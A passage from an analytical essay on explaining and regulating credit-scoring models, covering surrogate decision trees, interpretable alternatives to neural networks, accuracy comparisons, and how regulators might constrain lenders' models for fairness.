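They propose three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reconsider a refusal. The applicant might show that the lender's data about them are wrong and that the correct data would lead to approval. They might provide relevant information that the model didn't use. Or the lender might find that equally good models disagree. If it trained ten models in the same way, all with similar accuracy, and six refused the applicant while four approved, at least four of the models must be wrong. If the lender has no reason to prefer the model it chose, it should put the chance of a mistake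 at 40% or more.

The last idea is the most original and the hardest to put into practice, because lenders would have to keep and run many models. It would most affect applicants near the cut-off, where similar models naturally disagree, and a bank could reply that it has to set a cut-off somewhere. The idea would still be more useful to the applicant than a list of feature contributions.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, fears that banks will meet the new EU duty to explain automated credit assessments with technical output that complies on paper but gives consumers nothing to act on, a "regulatory fiction". He proposes a justification like a judge's, which sets out the facts, the relevant rules and the reasoning that connects them, rather than a record of the internal process behind the decision.

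The comparison has a weakness, because a litigant can appeal a judge's written reasons on their merits, whereas a bank could attach a persuasive justification to a score that the network reached in some other way. A US lender that did this would break the rule that the reasons it gives must match the factors it scored.

Defenders of explanations reasonably reply that a counterfactual identifies the key facts behind a decision, and so gives people something to dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) quotes this argument. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* similarly argues that US refusal notices help people challenge decisions based on inaccurate data. Freiesleben and colleagues accept wrong data as a ground for reversal, so the two sides agree on this point.

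Zest AI, which sells credit models and took part in the FinRegLab tests, goes further in *Model explainability reexplained* (2025). It claims that its own method produces accurate reasons from complex models, and accuses older firms of using the issue to push lenders towards "interpretable" models. Zest AI stands to gain as much from this conclusion as Equifax does from the opposite one.

The defenders show that accurate reasons help people whose files contain errors. Such reasons do much less for people whose files are correct but whom the model has misjudged. Inaccurate reasons help neither group and may lead the first to look for errors in the wrong part of their files.

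### What to use the tree for

A global tree can give the public general information about how a lender decides. Using the tree for the 1,000 applicants, the lender could truthfully publish that it refuses about 70% of people who missed a payment in the past year and approves 95% of people with no missed payment and low debts. People could use this to decide whether to apply. Some courts have accepted general information like this. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court, which both required companies to disclose only the overall weight of each factor.

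That position has become harder to defend since the EU Court's Dun & Bradstreet ruling. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the Court specified in its press release that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision. Overall weights can't do this. As Górski points out, a model may give income half the overall weight and still turn one person down because of their credit history.

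A lender could take a possible reason from the tree's path and check it with the network. For each of the 120 people with a missed payment and low debts, it could remove the missed payment from the file, rerun the network and cite the missed payment only if the decision changed. This check would be sound, but the reason would come from the network. The tree would only supply the fact to test, and it would supply none for the 85. A lender that can rerun the network for every refused applicant can test all the facts in the file, so it doesn't need the tree to write the letter.

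## Would a simple model from the start do better?

Rudin argues that a lender who has to explain its decisions doesn't need a black-box network, and that a network with a surrogate tree attached is the wrong thing to build for a decision as serious as a loan. If the tree copies the network perfectly, the lender can use the tree alone. If the copy is imperfect, the tree is sometimes wrong about the network, and someone who has only the tree can't tell when.

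The first half of the dilemma holds for a perfect copy, but not always for a very good one. In an earlier example, a lender that made 10,000 loans had 400 defaults with a scorecard and 350 with a network, a difference worth £330,000. Suppose 15,000 people applied, and a tree makes the same decision as the network for all but 100 of them, refusing 50 who would have repaid and accepting 50 who will default. The tree's fidelity is 99.3%, but it has 400 defaults, the same as the scorecard.

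Those 100 disagreements are the most costly possible if the number of loans stays the same. If the tree and the network disagree mostly about people near the cut-off, where a loan roughly breaks even, swapping one borrower for another costs very little. A lender therefore can't tell from fidelity whether a tree is good enough to replace the network, and has to check the tree against repayments.

A common reply to the second half is that a rough copy can still help the network's supervisors, who can tolerate some errors when they want to know which borrowers it treats as risky. Rudin might accept this if nobody called the tree an explanation. She and her co-authors even add summaries to a credit model that people can already read. One such summary is that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts were on average less than 48 months old.

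She objects that the tree may do harm by making the network look respectable. In slides published by the Philadelphia Fed, she warns that explaining a black box "gives it unnecessary authority". Adding the tree also leaves the bank with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. These drawbacks are acceptable only if the network makes better decisions than a readable model would.

### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

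Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, which here means the share of defaulter-repayer pairs in which the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. Suppose a model gives two defaulters risks of 12% and 7%, and three repayers risks of 3%, 5% and 9%. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, all but the 7% defaulter and the 9% repayer, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, which makes models easy to compare, but it gives weight to pairs that any lender could rank easily.

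The evidence on credit data is mixed. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) trained models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. A team of economists compared models on about 300,000 US credit card accounts opened in 2012, with 518 facts about each.

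| AUC on new borrowers | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern European lender | 0.734 | | 0.792 |
| Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.669 | |
| US credit cards | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.864 |

At the Southern European lender, the best complex model puts about 58 more of every 1,000 pairs in the right order than logistic regression does, but in the other two cases it gains only three to five. The first gap is large enough to matter to any lender, while the others could easily disappear if the applicants changed a little. Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune their models extensively, so their boosted trees might have done better with more tuning, and they consider it well established that boosting beats logistic regression in credit scoring.

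Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She limits this claim to data with meaningful features and expects simple models to match complex ones only after preprocessing. Plain logistic regression fits a straight line to the effect of each input, such as income, unless the analyst first divides that input into bands. Alcarva compared a logistic regression with more complex models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a more flexible but still readable model would have closed.

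The best-known example of such a model comes from a 2018 competition. FICO released the home equity loan data that several of the studies above used, with 23 facts about each applicant, and asked researchers for an explainable model. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and one team broke the rules by submitting a model that people could read. The team's own paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says more mildly that the challenge did not necessarily ask for a globally interpretable model. FICO gave the entry its Recognition Award.

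*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which divides the 23 facts into groups, scores each group and combines the scores into one estimate of risk. Within a group, each fact adds points in steps. One fact is an outside agency's rating of the applicant, where a higher rating means a safer borrower. The model adds 0.782 points of risk if the rating is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81, then subtracts 1.094 from everyone who has a rating. Someone rated 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799, while someone rated 73 gets only the last two, for a total of 0.269. The developers don't allow negative steps, so a better rating can never raise the estimated risk.

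Chen and colleagues report that scoring each fact separately in this way lost no accuracy compared with other methods, and concluded that black-box models may not be necessary for assessing credit risk. But their data suited a simple model. According to the 2018 paper, each of the 23 facts was already meaningful by itself, and most algorithms perform almost equally well on data of this kind. A lender with thousands of raw transactions per customer might not get the same result.

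Small trees don't do as well as these other readable models. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022) compared a range of models on 4,445 short-term UK loans, 71% of which borrowers repaid. Logistic regression was right most often, at 79.1%, followed by a group of ten neural networks at 78.8%. An ordinary decision tree was right 75.1% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right 71% of the time, so the tree's improvement over that was only about half of the logistic regression's.

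Chen and colleagues say that standard decision trees are also hard to adapt to rules that lending models have to follow, such as risk rising with missed payments. So a lender that takes Rudin's advice should probably not replace its network with an eight-leaf tree. A scorecard or an additive model like the Duke team's would usually lose less.

Rudin also argues that readable models become more accurate over time because people can see what is wrong with them. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. A credit developer could benefit in the same way. But a developer can also notice a senseless split in a surrogate tree, so using a network doesn't rule out all of this benefit.

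A readable model can also be unfair. Alcarva's logistic regression did not use any sensitive attributes, yet the approval rate for a disadvantaged group was only 0.67 times the rate for others. For the neural network, the ratio was 0.58. One bias-correction method raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, which is still higher than the uncorrected logistic regression's.

### Letting the network teach the tree

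A lender could also train a network, grow an eight-leaf tree from the network's outputs, and lend with the tree. The path through the tree would then give the real reasons for each decision, so the tree's fidelity to the network would no longer matter. The lender would only need to know whether this tree predicts defaults better than a tree of the same size grown directly from repayment records.

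A tree trained to copy the network might do better than one trained directly on defaults, because the network's estimates vary less by chance. Suppose a leaf contains 31 borrowers whose true default rate is 10%. The share who default has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points, so it could easily be 3% or 19%. If the network's estimates for the same borrowers typically differ from their average by 3 points, the standard error of that average is only about 0.5 points. Using these steadier estimates helps both in choosing the tree's questions and in setting the numbers in its leaves.

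The taught tree also learns the network's mistakes. If the network underestimates this group's risk by four points, so will the tree, however many cases the lender generates. The advantage of teaching shrinks as real data accumulate. With 3,100 borrowers in the leaf, the standard error of the actual default rate is also about 0.5 points. Teaching should therefore help most when a lender has few borrowers or few defaults.

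Craven and Shavlik's original tests of TREPAN support the idea. On all four problems, its trees predicted new cases better than trees that conventional algorithms grew directly from the real outcomes. But none of the problems involved lending, and the conventional algorithms were greedy ones from the 1990s. The exact methods described earlier often add a few points of accuracy to a small tree without any network. In Rudin's example of direct training, an algorithm that searches for the best list of if-then rules produced three rules about age and past crimes that predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

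In lending, the evidence for teaching a simple model to imitate a complex one mostly concerns scorecards. A developer normally awards points to a band by comparing the borrowers in it who repaid with those who defaulted. If a band contains 40 borrowers and none of them defaulted, that calculation fails because it implies no risk at all. Computer Weekly's *Combining machine learning and scorecards to assess credit risk* describes a tool that instead sets the points to match the scores of an ensemble of trees. The tool's developers say that the resulting scorecard is almost as predictive as the ensemble, and that the tool makes powerful scorecards possible where cases are sparse. Although they have a product to promote, their claim makes statistical sense.

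In the BBVA mortgage test described earlier, by contrast, trees copied from a boosted model did worse than predicting that everyone would repay. The test didn't include a tree trained directly on the outcomes, so it doesn't show which kind of tree is better. A lender can easily compare the two by growing one eight-leaf tree from the network's probabilities and another from real defaults, then testing both on later borrowers.

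### A regulator who sees only a summary

If the network does predict better than any readable model, there is a stronger case for keeping it and overseeing it with a rough description. The economists' study of US credit cards sets out when a regulator should allow this.

In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions. The regulator also wants accuracy, but has another aim as well, such as a smaller gap in scores between ethnic groups. The regulator can permit only models simple enough to read in full, which lets it control them completely. Alternatively, it can permit any model but see only a short description of it, and set rules for what that description must look like.

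The description is a straight-line formula. The regulator picks five facts and finds the formula, with a slope for each fact, that best reproduces the model's outputs from those facts alone. The regulator then sets the slopes it wants, and the lender must adjust its model until the description matches. The lender can do as it likes with everything the five facts leave out. In one case, the regulator's slope for past late payments was lower than the lender's, which took about 1.1 points off the predicted default rate for every extra 10 percentage points in the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been in arrears.

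In the theory, the regulator does better by allowing a complex model if the difference between its ideal model and the lender's preferred model is easier to describe in a few facts than the ideal model itself. Suppose the two sides disagree only about how to treat people with home equity loans. A description that covers home equity loans then gives the regulator all the control it needs, while a ban on complex models would reduce accuracy on every other fact. Simple models do better if the disagreement is large and complicated.

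The economists then tested this on the credit card data, inferring ethnicity from names and addresses because they had no direct record of it. The lender in the test approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The economists tried two descriptions, each with five facts. The general one used the facts that best predicted repayment, and the targeted one used those that best predicted whether a borrower belonged to a minority.

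| Model | Gap in approval rates, in percentage points | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Boosted trees, general description | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Boosted trees, targeted description | 0.0 | 0.103 |
| Five-fact formula, the lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Five-fact formula, the regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.114 |

The simple models also reduced the gap a great deal, so the regulator could have got most of what it wanted by banning complex models, but it would have lost more accuracy than with the targeted description. Giving every borrower the same prediction would produce an error of about 0.130. The boosted model with the targeted description kept roughly three-quarters of the unconstrained model's improvement over that baseline, while the regulator's five-fact formula kept a little over two-fifths.

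In a second test, the regulator worried about a recession in which a particular group of risky borrowers would all default. Complex models with a constraint again beat simple ones. The regulator's choice of description made little difference, because similar facts about borrowers predicted both ordinary defaults and recession defaults.

The comparison favours the complex model in two ways. First, the only simple model tested was a linear formula. The ranking held when the economists allowed ten or twenty facts, but they did not try a more flexible readable model like the one that won FICO's award. On the same data, a logistic regression with all 518 facts came within 0.005 of the best AUC, so most of the simple model's disadvantage comes from using so few facts. Second, the theory assumes that the lender only wants to predict well. A lender that wanted to discriminate could do so through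 the facts that the description leaves out.

The regulator also has to decide when to look. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes three stages: before training, between training and use, and after the model is in use. The constraint on the description belongs to the middle stage. A later check on actual approvals would catch what it missed, but only after the lender had refused people. A US federal regulator may not want to close such a gap, now that the CFPB's rule no longer recognises the effects test, but a state with its own rule might.

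The descriptions in these tests were formulas, not trees, but much of the theory also applies to trees. If the regulator fixes a tree's questions in advance, the description consists of the model's average score in each leaf. The regulator could set those averages and leave the lender free to rank people within each leaf.

Suppose a tree splits only on missed payments, and the network's predicted repayment rate averages 94% for people with none and 84% for the rest. In the majority group, 80% have no missed payments, compared with 50% in the minority. The tree accounts for a 3-point gap between the groups' average scores. If the network also scores minority applicants 2 points lower within each leaf, because more of them have thin credit files, the full gap is 5 points. The regulator can cut the gap to 3.5 points by halving the difference between the two leaves, but it can't reduce the 2-point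 gap within each leaf.

A tree that split on thin files could reach those 2 points, so the most faithful tree may not be the best one for this job. The regulator would want a tree grown to separate the groups, even if it copied the network badly overall. The regulator would also have to keep the splits fixed. If the lender could refit the tree each time the network changed, even a slight change might alter the first split and make last year's targets meaningless.

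### Between the scorecard and the network

Several models try to get most of a network's accuracy while remaining readable, and they often use a black box somewhere in the process.

The explainable boosting machine gives each fact its own curve and adds the curves up. It builds them with small trees, each using only one fact. A tree for income corrects a little of the error, then a tree for debts corrects a little of what remains, and so on through all the facts, for up to ten thousand rounds. The income trees add up to the income curve. Ordinary boosted trees mix several facts in each tree, so they can't be separated into one curve per fact.

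Schwartz and colleagues found that on Lending Club data this model had an AUC of 0.674, slightly better than the boosted trees. They then ranked the 87 facts with SHAP by their importance to the boosted trees, and found hardly any gain from using more than the top ten. With ten curves, a lender can see directly what an applicant lost on each fact, as it can with a scorecard.

A shorter list of facts is also less likely to contain a mistake. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires, which have over 130 items, will contain at least one error. At that rate, about 10% of files with ten facts would contain a mistake, as would almost every file with 518. An applicant can also reasonably check ten facts for mistakes.

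A sum of curves can't express combinations of facts, so it can't match a network that refuses only people with both a missed payment and high debts. The explainable boosting machine can add curves for pairs of facts, but when Schwartz and colleagues added nine pairs, their measure of accuracy improved by at most 0.4%. One pair seemed to show that people with small loans and high salaries were riskier than people with large loans and low salaries, which makes no financial sense. On data where combinations matter more, dropping the pairs would reduce accuracy more.

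Penalised logistic tree regression handles combinations of facts by using rules from tiny trees. For each fact, it fits a tree with one question and turns the answer into a yes-or-no input, such as "income above £20,000". For each pair of facts, it fits a tree with two questions and creates another input, such as "no missed payments, but debts above 35% of income". It then fits a logistic regression to the original facts and all the new inputs, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Ten facts produce up to 65 inputs, and 87 facts produce almost 4,000.

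Schwartz and colleagues found this model less accurate than either the explainable boosting machine or the boosted trees. GARP, a professional body for risk managers, raises other doubts about such hybrids. If an algorithm expands the list of possible inputs thirtyfold, the procedure for choosing among them can become unstable. GARP also asks whether it is fair to count a highly synthetic input as a single one. A regression with ten such inputs may look as short as a ten-line scorecard but take much longer to understand.

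Fast-and-frugal trees are simpler still. At every question, at least one answer leads straight to a decision, as in the lopsided tree described earlier. Gadzinski and Castello grew one with five questions from the UK loans, beginning with whether the applicant had spent five years in their current job. They then trained ten neural networks on the same five facts and plotted how the networks' predictions changed with each fact and each pair of facts. Based on these plots, they swapped two of the questions and added two conditions. For example, someone with five to ten years in the job now also needed a clean record. The tree's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 76.6%.

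Most of that improvement came from approving more people. The original tree approved 76% of the borrowers who repaid and turned away 64% of those who defaulted. The revised tree approved 90% of those who repaid but turned away only 42% of those who defaulted. For every 100 applicants, it accepts about ten more good borrowers and six more bad ones. This is worthwhile only if a default costs less than about 1.6 times what a repaid loan earns, but for the invented lender the ratio is ten. The logistic regression approved more of the good borrowers than the revised tree and turned away more of the bad ones.
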